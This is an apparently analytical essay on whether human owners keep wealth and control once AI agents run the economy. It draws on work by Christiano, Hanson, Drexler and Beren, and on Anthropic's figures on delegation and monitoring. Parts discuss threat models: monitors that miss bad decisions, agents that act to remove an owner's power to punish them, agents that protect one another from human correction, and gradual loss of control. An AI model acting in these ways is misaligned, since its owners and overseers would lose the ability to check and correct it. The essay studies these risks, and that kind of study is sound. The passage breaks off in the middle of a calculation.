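An owner's wealth could easily grow at a rate 10 percent lower than other owners' wealth. If capital doubles every year and the others reinvest everything, this happens to an owner who spends 13 percent of the income, or who pays a fund manager an annual fee of just under 7 percent of assets. As long as machines own nothing, any share of wealth one person loses this way goes to other people.

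Without gains in energy efficiency, an economy that doubled forty times would use about a twentieth of the Sun's output. If growth stopped after thirteen doublings, near the Earth's energy limit, the same owner would keep about 40 percent of the original share and be about 3,300 times richer.

Many people would hardly call a smaller share of wealth a loss if they were much better off overall. Thompson asks in Stratechery whether it matters who owns the robots if every material desire is met. The blogger Zvi writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a world where he was a thousand times richer and never aged while other people owned galaxies.

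Greater wealth would help owners less with scarce goods such as land, because machines cannot make more of the Earth's surface. If land prices rose in line with bidders' total wealth, an owner who had become 70 billion times richer could buy only one hectare, compared with sixteen before.

The same thing could happen with sunlight. The Earth absorbs about 15 megawatts of it for each person alive, and the average person now uses about 2.5 kilowatts of power. Suppose that owners start with equal shares of all wealth and bid for this energy, and that each gets a part equal to their current share of wealth. An owner who keeps a sixteenth of the original share can buy more than 900 kilowatts. If the owner's wealth doubles 25 percent less often than the economy does, that falls to 15 kilowatts, still six times what the average person uses today. But if it doubles only half as often, the owner gets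 14 watts. A human body needs about 100 watts from food, so someone a million times richer than today might be unable to afford enough sunlight to grow enough food to live on. Power beamed down from space would face the same heat limit as nuclear power.

This squeeze might come late. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5 percent of world income, and think this share may stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100 percent only when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. People who already owned farmland, unlike tenants, could protect themselves by refusing to sell it. They would also be rich on paper if land on Earth rises sharply in value, as Astral Codex Ten's Alexander expects.

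### Patient values

A person can keep a fortune but use it for different purposes over time. Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, therefore asks which values come to control resources, rather than which people. He counts anything that resources might serve as a value, from the welfare of all future people to one man's comfort. Most people have several values that conflict. For example, an owner might want a yacht now and a monument that will stand for ten thousand years. If he buys the yacht and keeps the monument money invested, then once that money has doubled enough times, nearly all his fortune will serve the monument, even though his tastes have not changed.

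In Christiano's simple model of the whole world, each year's resources produce the next year's, and whoever controls the old resources controls the new ones. Owners whose values favor spending early lose share to owners whose values allow them to wait. Eventually very patient owners control nearly everything, and shares stop changing.

Christiano calls this model naive because it doesn't describe history. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. He thinks the main reason is that people matter, and nobody can control what the next generation will want. Somebody with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of its income, since most income goes to wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners also die, and the managers who take over never share their values exactly.

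Machine intelligence could remove each of these obstacles. An owner with 1 percent of all resources would own about 1 percent of the machines that did the work, and so would receive 1 percent of what used to be wages. Christiano thinks owners could probably choose their machines' values directly, eventually. They could then appoint a manager that shared their values exactly and never died. If machines gained political representation, those with the owner's values would have 1 percent of the machine vote, so there would be no particular reason to expect governments to redistribute the fortune.

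He also considers whether luck would erode an owner's share. Random events might keep passing some of the owner's gains to strangers, but in an automated world the strangers would be machines. A shrewd owner with 1 percent of everything would also own 1 percent of those machines, and so would get back about as much as was lost.

Christiano considers it plausible but far from certain that the distribution of influence will become fixed soon after human-level AI arrives. This would not necessarily benefit the people who were rich at the time. If an owner wanted monuments, a perfectly faithful manager could keep building them long after the owner had died or come to prefer yachts. Christiano also worries that influence might shift to machines with alien values during the transition, which could not happen if every agent stayed faithful.

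### Whether today's capital becomes tomorrow's

Zvi grants that growing inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he thinks they left several unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had already argued against this premise in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*.

Beren compares humans who own an AI economy to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became minor figures over the next one or two centuries, even in countries without a violent revolution, and even though they had started with most of the capital and control of politics, and industry needed enormous investment. The most profitable capital was now in factories, canals and railways. Beren expects AI to create new forms of capital too, perhaps including ownership of AI minds or computing power.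 He thinks owning most of today's capital might even make people slower to move to them.

Owners could try to keep their share by owning a little of everything, but this is difficult, according to Beren, because most growth in such periods comes from new firms, and the best of them may hardly need outside money. Many industrialists borrowed enough for one mill or mine and built everything else from its profits, so they never sold the shares that a fund would have needed to buy. Patel suggests that the Rockefellers' descendants might now be trillionaires if index funds, which hold shares in many companies at once, had existed in time. A small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of today's value, and families who had invested elsewhere missed the gains.

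Beren also argues that owners would lose wealth to others even if they acted together as a monopoly. To take all the profit from a new venture, they would need to know exactly how much it could pay. Medieval landlords could take nearly all the profit from a field because its yield was well known and the tenants had nowhere else to go. But a landlord couldn't tell what a plot was worth to someone who planned to build a factory there, so the industrialist kept the difference between that value and the rent.

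If 1 percent of the old owners' holdings passed to newcomers in each round of growth, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Beren thinks the actual loss has been far larger, and that established owners have probably captured less than half of new value. If newcomers took half of the wealth created in each doubling, then after forty doublings the old owners would have about a hundred-thousandth of the total but be about 11 million times richer. This fits Beren's expectation that humans with capital may live far better than today while their share of the economy falls towards zero.

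The comparison with aristocrats is weaker if AI agents are faithful to their owners. Landlords lost out because industrialists knew more, but owners with their own superintelligent agents might know as much as their competitors. The industrialists were also human, whereas humans as a whole would lose their share only if AI agents held property for themselves, as Beren assumes they will. Zvi thinks that if the law allowed this, AI agents would end up with all the capital, because the best returns would go to the agents whose task was to earn them. If every agent's earnings belonged to some human, Beren's argument would mainly show that wealth might move from today's rich to other people.

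### Hanson's economy of emulations

*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) summarises Hanson's book about an economy of emulations, or ems, in which humans do live on their investments. Most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand very clever, conscientious and productive people. Copying a worker is cheap, so the number of ems would grow as long as one more could earn more than it cost to run. Their population would soon grow toward trillions, pushing wages down nearly to subsistence level, which for an em mainly means the cost of computer hardware, energy and cooling. Ems would work for most of their waking hours, and many would be copies made for one short task and ended when it was done. The economy would double in size every month or faster.

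Official statistics might record a large labour share in this economy, since trillions of ems would earn wages. But the ems would have to spend nearly all of their wages on the hardware and energy that kept them running, so the money would go to whoever owned those things.

Humans could not compete with such workers. Hanson expects most humans to retire comfortably on their investments in the em economy. The ems would crowd into a few tall, hot cities, leaving humans in control of most of the rest of the Earth. He thinks the ems could easily buy this land but would not bother as long as their cities had enough energy, raw materials and cooling. Scarce land would therefore do humans little harm at first. But if the em economy started at the size of today's economy, with the same energy efficiency, and doubled every month, it would reach the Earth's energy limit in about thirteen months. The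 cities would then need the sunlight that falls on human land.

A typical em would run about a thousand times as fast as a person. It would experience a month as 83 years, so its world would seem fairly stable even though the economy doubled every month. The same economy would seem unstable to a human investor. Someone who took a month to move savings out of a declining industry would miss an entire doubling, unless a faithful agent had already moved the money.

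Small differences in initial savings would also grow large. Hanson expects assets to gain value about as fast as the economy grows. If the economy doubled every month, a person who invested $1,000 at the start and could leave it untouched for a year would end up with about $4 million. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, and Hanson warns that in a robot economy people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

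## The argument that agents decide and owners do not

Savings rates and dilution determine what an owner has on paper. They matter less if the owner's machines do something other than what the owner wants. The case for expecting this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents make nearly all decisions about what assets do.
2. Owners cannot check more than a tiny part of those decisions.
3. Agents have aims or tendencies of their own.
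4. Owners' commands and titles take effect only through agents.
5. So outcomes follow the agents' aims wherever these differ from the owners' aims.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If owners made the important decisions themselves, they could safely leave the rest to others. If they could check every decision, they could reverse the bad ones. If agents had no aims or tendencies of their own, they would have nothing to substitute for the owners' wishes. If owners could act without agents, they could overrule them.

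Even if the argument succeeds, how much owners would lose depends on how far their agents' aims differ from their own. An owner may never notice that an agent insures the factories a little too heavily, but would lose nearly everything to an agent that preferred to turn them into telescopes. The loss therefore depends partly on whether the aims stay fixed as agents copy themselves.

### How much people already delegate

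With trillions of agents and eight billion people, agents would make nearly all decisions because they would far outnumber people. The most detailed figures on delegation today come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies track the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies divide their computing power.

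For the first of these, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

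These are shares of work, which may differ a lot from shares of decisions. Anthropic compiled them from its own records, including office chat messages. It admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also has a commercial reason to make its progress look fast. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes a filing for the company's planned sale of shares to the public. In the filing, Anthropic credits Claude with more than 90 percent of code contributions in September and presents internal use of Claude as a way to strengthen its lead. It adds that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing AI's work.

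An outside assessment suggests that people still do more than the word "leads" might imply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help, but that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

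How much Anthropic's customers delegate to Claude varies with how they reach it. In an earlier sample, Anthropic found that in just over half of conversations on its website, users were learning, refining a task or asking for feedback. Customers whose own software calls Claude mostly handed over the whole task.

Counting decisions can also give the wrong idea of who is in charge. A family that hires an architect might make fifty choices about its new house while the builders make tens of thousands, and still get the house it wanted. Owners of AI agents could likewise keep the few decisions that determine the rest, such as what to build, how much to risk and when to stop.

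This works for the family because its members can picture a kitchen. Instructions determine less of the outcome when a task is longer and less familiar. Somebody who asks a group of agents to run a mining business on Mercury for thirty years can set a goal, but the agents will decide almost everything that affects the result, including which problems and options the owner hears about.

Competition could also take the few large decisions away from humans. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind firms that allow it. Human managers would then give way to AI without anyone intending to surrender authority. Each step would deepen the dependence, because only more AI can keep up with operations that AI already runs.

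Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, suggests how strong the pressure to drop human approval could be. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slow parts take up nearly all the time. Suppose a project takes ten hours, one of which a person spends approving it. If agents do the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, the project still takes about 65 minutes. A rival who drops the approval finishes in under six minutes and can complete twelve projects in those 65 minutes.

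Anthropic had encountered a mild form of this by June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had become the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in the company spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Without that wait, the same sessions would take a fifth as long.

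So agents would almost certainly make the ordinary decisions in this scenario. Whether they would also make the large ones depends on how much delay owners will accept. An owner who alone insisted on approving them might lose the business, but a rule that bound every competitor would remove most of that disadvantage.

### What an owner can check

If eight billion people shared a trillion agents equally, each person would own 125. If each agent made 1,000 decisions a day, one owner's agents would make 125,000. An owner who reviewed one decision a minute for eight hours would get through 480, or about 0.4 percent. Reviewing them all would take about 260 people working full time, and there are not enough people to do that for every owner.

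Agents now make close to a thousand decisions a day each. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each made a little over 1,000 decisions a day. Superintelligent agents might each make a million a day, and an owner with 125 of them would then see 0.0004 percent of their decisions. Full review is even harder for wealthy people because they can have more agents. A person with a million agents, each making only 1,000 decisions a day, would see about one decision in two million.

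A minute is also very little time to judge a decision made by something cleverer than the reader. A contract clause may look harmless until someone compares it with four hundred others. At Anthropic, some teams could spend more than half the working week reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's internal study. Business Today reports that the share of staff's interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and overseeing AI systems rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the following spring.

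But the people who control large organisations don't check everything that happens in them. Tax offices audit a small share of returns, and most people still pay roughly what they owe. Owners could similarly rely on random checks, rewards and penalties, and monitoring by other AI systems.

Samples work well against common faults. If a fraction p of decisions are bad and the owner reviews n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad decision is

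1 − (1 − p)^n

For an owner who reviews 480 a day, this gives:

| Share of decisions that are bad | Chance of finding one in a day | Chance of finding one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 38 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 percent | 76 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05 percent | 1.4 percent |

Sampling would soon reveal an agent that habitually overpaid its suppliers, but a single decision to sign the factories over to somebody else would have a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in that day's sample, and by evening it might be too late to undo. The table's figures also depend on the owner recognising a bad decision on reading it.

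A large enough penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. An owner who catches 0.4 percent of bad decisions must threaten a penalty about 260 times as large as whatever the agent gains from each one. Governments can make such threats because people fear fines and prison. An AI agent might care about deletion, or about losing future work, if its aims depend on staying in operation. Even then, the threat deters the agent only if it expects the owner to be able to carry it out. The threat would not deter a decision that removed the owner's ability to punish it, which is the kind of decision owners have most reason to fear.

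AI checkers could read everything, and Anthropic already uses them this way. Mint reports that an online monitor screens every action by the company's research agents before they carry it out. In August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. A separate system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, after which about 50 cases reach a person. Business Today reports that this system flags only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see at most about one in a million this way. They see much more of the agents' work when they direct it and review code.

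Nobody can judge how well the monitor works from the number of decisions it blocks, because nobody knows how many bad ones it lets through. Suppose that 125 of one owner's 125,000 daily decisions are bad and that the monitor misses 5 percent of the bad ones. About six bad decisions get through each day. If the owner adds two equally accurate monitors whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only about one gets through every two months. If the added monitors are copies of the first, they would tend to miss the same six each day.

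False alarms are also a problem. If a checker wrongly flags 1 percent of good decisions, the owner receives about 1,250 false alarms a day but has time to read only 480. Anthropic uses more AI to sort the alarms, so the result depends on whether that AI sorts them honestly and accurately.

An owner can rely on AI checkers only if the checkers understand the decisions, do not share the faults they are looking for, and report truthfully. The owner could choose older and weaker systems whose behaviour is better known. These might do well where checking is much easier than doing the work, as with many mathematical proofs or the load on a bridge. They would probably do badly at judging whether a thirty-year plan serves the owner, because that takes much of the skill needed to write the plan.

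Owners could review only a tiny part of what their agents did, but they would not lose control for that reason alone. They would lose it if they also had no trustworthy checkers. Whether they had such checkers would depend on whether capable AI systems have aims or tendencies that their owners would dislike.

### Services instead of agents

Superintelligence might not involve agents with aims of their own. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people picture advanced AI as a single actor pursuing goals because early writers had little real AI to study and reasoned by analogy with people instead. He prefers to start from what AI developers make, which is systems that perform tasks. He calls these tasks services, and each one uses limited time and resources.

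Drexler's clearest example is translation. A superintelligent translator might draw on extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, because all of this improves translations. But it only turns one piece of text into another, and has no goal beyond that. Drexler expects AI to provide a growing range of services, eventually including the development of new ones, and calls the result Comprehensive AI Services. In such a world, superintelligence would be a collection of technologies that people used, and no single system would have plans for the world's future.

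Drexler accepts that some AI systems would have to plan and act as agents, such as self-driving cars and systems that direct troops in battle, but he expects each to have a limited job. For larger undertakings, he thinks planning systems would offer options to people, who would not want to give up their power. A commander could ask for several plans that made different trade-offs between damage to enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion, and then pick one. The planning systems could also use a model that predicts which actions people would object to. Drexler therefore worries more about how the people in charge would use AI than about AI acting against them.

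Anthropic's figures fit this account fairly well, since people still give Claude its tasks and supervise the work.

The account is weaker when growth is very fast. Drexler's commander has time to choose because, as he notes, strategy unfolds relatively slowly. If production doubled every day, the plans would be badly out of date within a week, and owners would be tempted to hand over the choice as well. Choosing which options to offer also gives the planner considerable power. If it considers ten thousand plans and shows the owner five, its selection may matter more than the owner's.

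Some owners would also want agents with open-ended goals, such as keeping a company ahead of its rivals or managing a fortune long after its owner's death. Drexler accepts that somebody could cause serious harm by training a system to maximise money and releasing it on the internet. If such agents earned more than bounded services, their numbers could grow even though most people preferred the safer kind.

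The argument only requires that systems have tendencies, and bounded services could have them. If a translation system with no goals of its own slightly softened every insult, diplomats all over the world would receive milder messages than their counterparts had sent. If the world's trillions of systems came from a few designs, one tendency could shift a vast number of decisions in the same direction. Present systems already behave in ways nobody asked for. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* mentions that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September 2026.

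Drexler gives good reasons to think that superintelligence need not have large aims of its own. The worst version of the argument would not apply to a world that used only bounded services. But people would have to keep choosing such services even when open-ended agents were more profitable.

### Whether owners could act without agents

A title to a factory is an entry in a register, and it has effect because registrars, judges, bailiffs and guards act on it. Commands, too, have always depended on other people to carry them out. In the scenario, AI agents would do most of this work, perhaps including that of courts and police, so an owner who asked for help against a disobedient agent might be asking another agent much like it.

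Hendrycks and colleagues compare switching the machines off by hand to shutting down a national power grid, which people could do only by causing immense harm. By the time owners tried it, people's livelihoods would depend on AI systems, and they might have lost the skills to run things themselves. Because an off switch would stop everything at once, it would be a crude way to reject one bad contract. The threat of using it might still give the owner some bargaining power if the owner could survive the shutdown and the agents had reason to avoid it.

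Owners could also turn agents against each other. Even if commands take effect only through agents, an owner need not depend on any particular one. If the agent that manages a mine disobeys, the owner can send another to replace it, provided that some agent is willing and able to do so. Owners would lose this option if nearly all agents shared the same unwanted tendency, or if agents with different aims preferred to protect one another from human interference. Agents might also uphold human property rights for reasons of their own, much as people respect the property of neighbours they don't particularly like.

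### Managers, mayors of the palace and slave soldiers

Economists have long studied a milder form of this difficulty, the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) hires another (the agent) who has other interests and knows more about the work. An estate agent, for example, may advise a quick sale because waiting another month for a better price would earn the owner thousands but the agent very little. Principals respond by paying for results, auditing accounts, getting second opinions, and dismissing or suing agents who cheat.

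These remedies often work even when the agent is much cleverer than the principal. People with no legal training hire brilliant lawyers and usually get reasonable service, because the lawyer wants more clients, a rival can review the file, and a professional body can end the lawyer's career. In this scenario, however, the rivals, auditors, professional body and courts could all be made up of similar agents, so every remedy would depend on the same kind of agent it was meant to control.

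The argument also differs from a story about violent takeover, in which somebody breaks the law on a particular day. Hendrycks and colleagues separate three routes to losing control: someone might release a dangerous AI on purpose, AI research that runs itself might go wrong by accident, or society might gradually hand over decisions until it can no longer take them back. On the gradual route, people give up authority through small choices that each save time or money. Defences against a coup would not help because there would be nobody to arrest, but people would have more time to notice and object.

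Ordinary companies have already separated ownership from control without ruining their owners. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined the 200 largest American companies outside banking and finance. In 44 percent of them, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, shares were so widely scattered that managers were effectively in charge and could choose their own successors. Shareholders no longer directed these companies, but most went on collecting dividends, and American shareholders as a group did very well over the following decades.

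Managers had several reasons to keep paying shareholders. They sometimes needed to raise new money, and investors who had received nothing would not have provided it. A raider could buy enough shares to dismiss them. Later laws required companies to publish regular accounts, and courts heard complaints from shareholders. These pressures all came from people the managers did not control. The example supports the claim that owners can lose the power to decide, but it counts against assuming that they will then lose the benefits. How far it applies to AI agents depends on whether anything outside the agents could still put pressure on them.

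The Merovingian kings of the Franks had less protection. Their dynasty ruled much of what is now France, Belgium and western Germany from the fifth century. The mayor of the palace originally managed the royal household, but later mayors led armies and controlled who received land and offices. After Pippin of Herstal won the battle of Tertry in 687, his family dominated the kingdom while Merovingians remained kings. Pippin's son Charles Martel left the throne empty for the last four years of his rule. In 751 Charles's son, Pippin the Short, took the crown with the pope's approval and sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery.

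The kings therefore kept their title for 64 years after Tertry. The arrangement was useful to the mayors, because other nobles might not have accepted one of their own as king, and it lasted until the pope offered another source of legitimacy. Much of the evidence for how helpless the kings had become comes from writers who served the new dynasty and had reason to exaggerate. But the outline is clear enough to show that rulers can keep a respected title for two generations after losing power and then lose it quickly.

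The Mamluks are a harder case for anyone who hopes to rely on faithful agents. Muslim rulers had bought slave soldiers since the ninth century. They preferred boys from distant lands, who would have no local family or allies and depend on their master for everything. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih Ayyub built a large force of these Mamluks, and they served him well. After he died in 1249, his son Turanshah began to promote his own followers in their place, and in 1250 the Mamluks killed Turanshah. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

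Al-Salih chose his agents for loyalty and trained them from boyhood, and as far as he could tell, he succeeded. But they were loyal to the man who had bought them, and that loyalty did not pass to his heir. A family that sets up a trust with AI managers might face the same problem if the managers serve the founder's wishes and the grandchildren want something else.

Unlike some slave soldiers, the Ottoman janissaries never took the throne. They deposed several sultans and killed Osman II in 1622, but each time another member of the same dynasty took his place. In 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries with artillery and other loyal troops. He could regain control because he had a second armed force, which the last Merovingians did not.

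We can't use these cases to estimate how likely agents are to take power from their owners, because historians write much more about the stewards who became kings than about the many thousands who ran estates honestly until they retired. The servants were also human, so they could want a throne and could die before getting one, whereas AI agents might have no interest in titles and no need to hurry. The lesson that carries over best is that owners benefit from having some force, money or institution that their servants do not control.

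### An economy in which nobody rebels

Production could stop serving people even if every agent followed its instructions. Scott Alexander's essay *Ascended Economy?*, from his earlier blog Slate Star Codex, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. Eventually, a mother buys one of the cars and drives her child to football practice.

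Alexander then removes these people one at a time. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the shares. The customer changes too, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, factories and eventually spacecraft, and official statistics would show spectacular growth, but nobody would benefit.

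In the smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. By selling to each other, they could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander does not know whether a whole economy could fall into such a loop, though he notes that one would be enough.

Alexander also gives a good reason to doubt it. The first companies had to sell to people, and later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should lead back to what some person wanted. Ownership works the same way, since people made the first investments and remain the "stockholders of last resort", even if they own a factory through many layers of funds. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop, but he sees no reason why anyone would want to.

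The loss could still happen by accident if there were enough layers. Suppose each company meets 99 percent of its customer's needs. After a hundred layers, only 37 percent of the original purpose would be left, or less than 1 percent if each company met 95 percent. This overstates the loss from faults that customers can see, because a steelmaker that ships the wrong steel loses the sale. It applies better to faults that no buyer has a reason to correct. Alexander's example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. The platforms might make money, but it is hard to say whose needs they would meet.

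Constant reinvestment is a more likely route than a closed loop. It may be sensible for a few years, since people can consume more later. But Trammell and Patel expect rich families to bind their heirs to keep saving. If they do, and AI trustees enforce the instruction forever, the living owners may never receive the benefits.

A commenter on Alexander's essay thought consumers would be much harder to remove than managers or investors. There are billions of them, and even if most became economically irrelevant, the few million who owned the first AI systems would be exceptionally rich and would still want things. The commenter added that the economy could change only as fast as people put AI in charge. Both points are reasonable for the early years, but they are weaker once agents appoint other agents and human consumption is a tiny part of a much larger economy.

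Alexander thought superintelligence would probably transform the world from inside a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it. He considered an ascended economy more plausible if AI improved gradually and many companies reached superintelligence at around the same time. In that case he expected the first few years to go fairly well, especially if governments or charities gave every citizen some shares. But he thought a company told to maximise shareholder value might later keep increasing that number regardless of whether the shareholders were alive to spend the money.

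The owners in this economy still have their shares and are free to spend the income. An owner could order an agent to stop reinvesting and have a house built. But the house would be built only if the agent still did what its owner wanted, after however many generations of copying separated it from the one the owner first bought.

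## Whether agents would stay faithful through trillions of copies

An owner would not need to understand what a faithful agent did. Patients who take the pills a good doctor prescribes usually get better without knowing any pharmacology. Similarly, the owner of a mining business on Mercury could keep the business and its profits while understanding few of the agent's decisions. If every agent were this faithful, the argument that agents rather than owners decide would fail.

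### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) uses a thought experiment to estimate how much owners would keep in that case. Suppose that AI systems with aims no human shares control 1 percent of the world's resources, and that 99 groups of people control 1 percent each. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI systems can, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should end up with about 1 percent of the total, and people would keep about 99 percent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher.

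The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an AI with unwanted aims could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence. "Stealing" here means copying, as in a game theory proof where one player copies the other's winning strategy. Christiano also requires the influence to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later how to use it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

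A rival AI's strategy is easiest to copy when it is to gather resources. If the rival gets rich by designing better batteries, a faithful AI can design batteries too and pay the profits into its owner's bank account. The owner doesn't have to know how the batteries work. Strategies that depend on allies are harder to copy. An AI might give its best prices to others that share its aims, and people could do the same for each other, but this works only for a side with at least as many potential allies as its rival, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse.

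Faithful agents would not stop dilution, so an owner who spent more than others did would still lose share.

Christiano says the assumption isn't really true, but he considers it close enough to the truth to act on while looking for ways it could fail. Most of the 23 readers who recorded a probability under his post were more doubtful. The 23 estimates that it is close enough ranged from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28 percent. These readers were a small, self-selected group, so their estimates are weak evidence about the assumption itself, but the argument left many of them unconvinced.

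One commenter accepted that people with 99 percent of all resources, faithful AI and no quarrels among themselves would probably keep their 99 percent. He was less sure how they would reach that position. He usually worries about cases in which people fail to make AI faithful but use it anyway, so that AI with unwanted aims has most of the resources early on. The symmetry argument would then offer little comfort, because people with faithful agents for only 1 percent of the world's resources would still have only 1 percent after copying their rivals' strategy perfectly.

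### Strategies that people could not copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and thinks unfaithful AI is the most important. If every clever AI system people could build had the fixed goal of filling the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else.

Several of the others arise because people are easier to harm than machines. An AI that doesn't need people could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems they live on, and a faithful AI could make no equally effective threat in return. Machines also need power stations and chip factories, though, so the advantage could go the other way. If an agent is built to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can also redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to almost nobody, but he might reasonably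 refuse to live like that. If people are easier to talk into a simple ideology than a complicated set of values, the ideology's supporters can also use persuasion more effectively than others can.

A ruthless minority could also gain from threats. In Christiano's example, agents that hold 1 percent of everything threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. Those who hold the other 99 percent can't usefully make the same threat, since they would lose far more by carrying it out. He has no strong view about how serious this problem is. He worries less about agents that don't mind risking a catastrophe and so use dangerous technology, since he thinks a deliberate attempt is more likely than an accident to kill everyone.

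The 99 groups might also fail to cooperate. AI systems with simple, explicit aims could agree on a compromise and act as one, while people argued about who should run a joint project. One of Christiano's solutions is a lottery in which the groups pool their resources and one winner controls the whole pool. Each group's expected influence stays the same, but 98 of the 99 end up with none, which many people would not call keeping control. He also suggests that people could divide the proceeds of joint projects fairly, or vote to forbid certain uses of the proceeds. He thinks such methods work well enough that coordination won't be a big problem.

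People also want things besides influence over the distant future. If the AI systems with 1 percent of resources devote everything to gaining that influence and people devote only a tenth of what they have, the AI systems could end up with about 9 percent of it. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that would be permanent only if the majority allowed it, since they might win it back by taxing savers.

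Christiano worries less about the rest of the list. Later generations have always wanted different things from their ancestors, and this is how most past attempts to control the future failed. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for our time had no good way to act on them. Christiano is fairly content for values to change this way, because he thinks later generations may well be wiser. Companies and bureaucracies can also develop goals of their own, but he considers them weaker than the people in them, since a company passes on most of its gains as wages and dividends. The last possibility is that civilisations like ours exist inside computer simulations, which he thinks would be strange but would not obviously break the assumption.

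Most of these failures would take away only part of people's influence. They also depend on people merely copying others, but a large majority can often do better. As Christiano points out, the majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's work, raised a more basic objection in the comments. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which roughly means that it keeps its user informed and accepts the user's corrections. Users make mistakes, and a corrigible agent that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than a rival that exploits them. People also can't copy a strategy they don't understand. An agent might serve its owner better by overruling the owner, but then the owner has to trust its judgement completely.

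Christiano replied that he has broad wishes in mind. The owner's order would be closer to "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits than to an instruction to start a car company. The agent could carry out that order using any strategy, including ones the owner could never follow. Wei Dai suspected Christiano of switching between two meanings, using narrow wishes to argue that the agent is safe and broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano denied that this hid an important problem, and said he meant what people would want after careful thought.

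This reply answers only part of Wei Dai's objection. Christiano says that a user can't necessarily tell whether they are still in control. An agent ordered to keep its owner in control therefore has to know what control means and care about preserving it, even when the mere appearance of control would satisfy the owner. Strategy-stealing can let the owner do without understanding the business, but the agent still needs the right aims, and in this scenario those aims also have to stay intact through trillions of copies.

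### Copying errors

An agent can be unfaithful because the original was flawed, because copying introduced an error, or because unfaithful variants multiplied faster than faithful ones. Copying errors are the easiest of these to prevent.

Drexler discussed copying errors in *Engines of Creation* in 1986. His remedy was redundancy, with spare parts and spare copies of the instructions so that one failure does no damage. Living things tolerate a fair number of errors, and evolution depends on them, but an engineer can design a machine to have hardly any.

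Suppose an agent consists of a trillion bits and each bit has a one in 10^15 chance of being copied wrongly. One copy in a thousand will then contain an error, so a trillion copies will include about a billion faulty ones. Now suppose each agent carries three copies of its instructions and takes a majority vote on every bit before passing them on. A bit comes out wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong in the same place. If p is the chance of one error, the chance of this is about

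3p² = 3 × 10^−30

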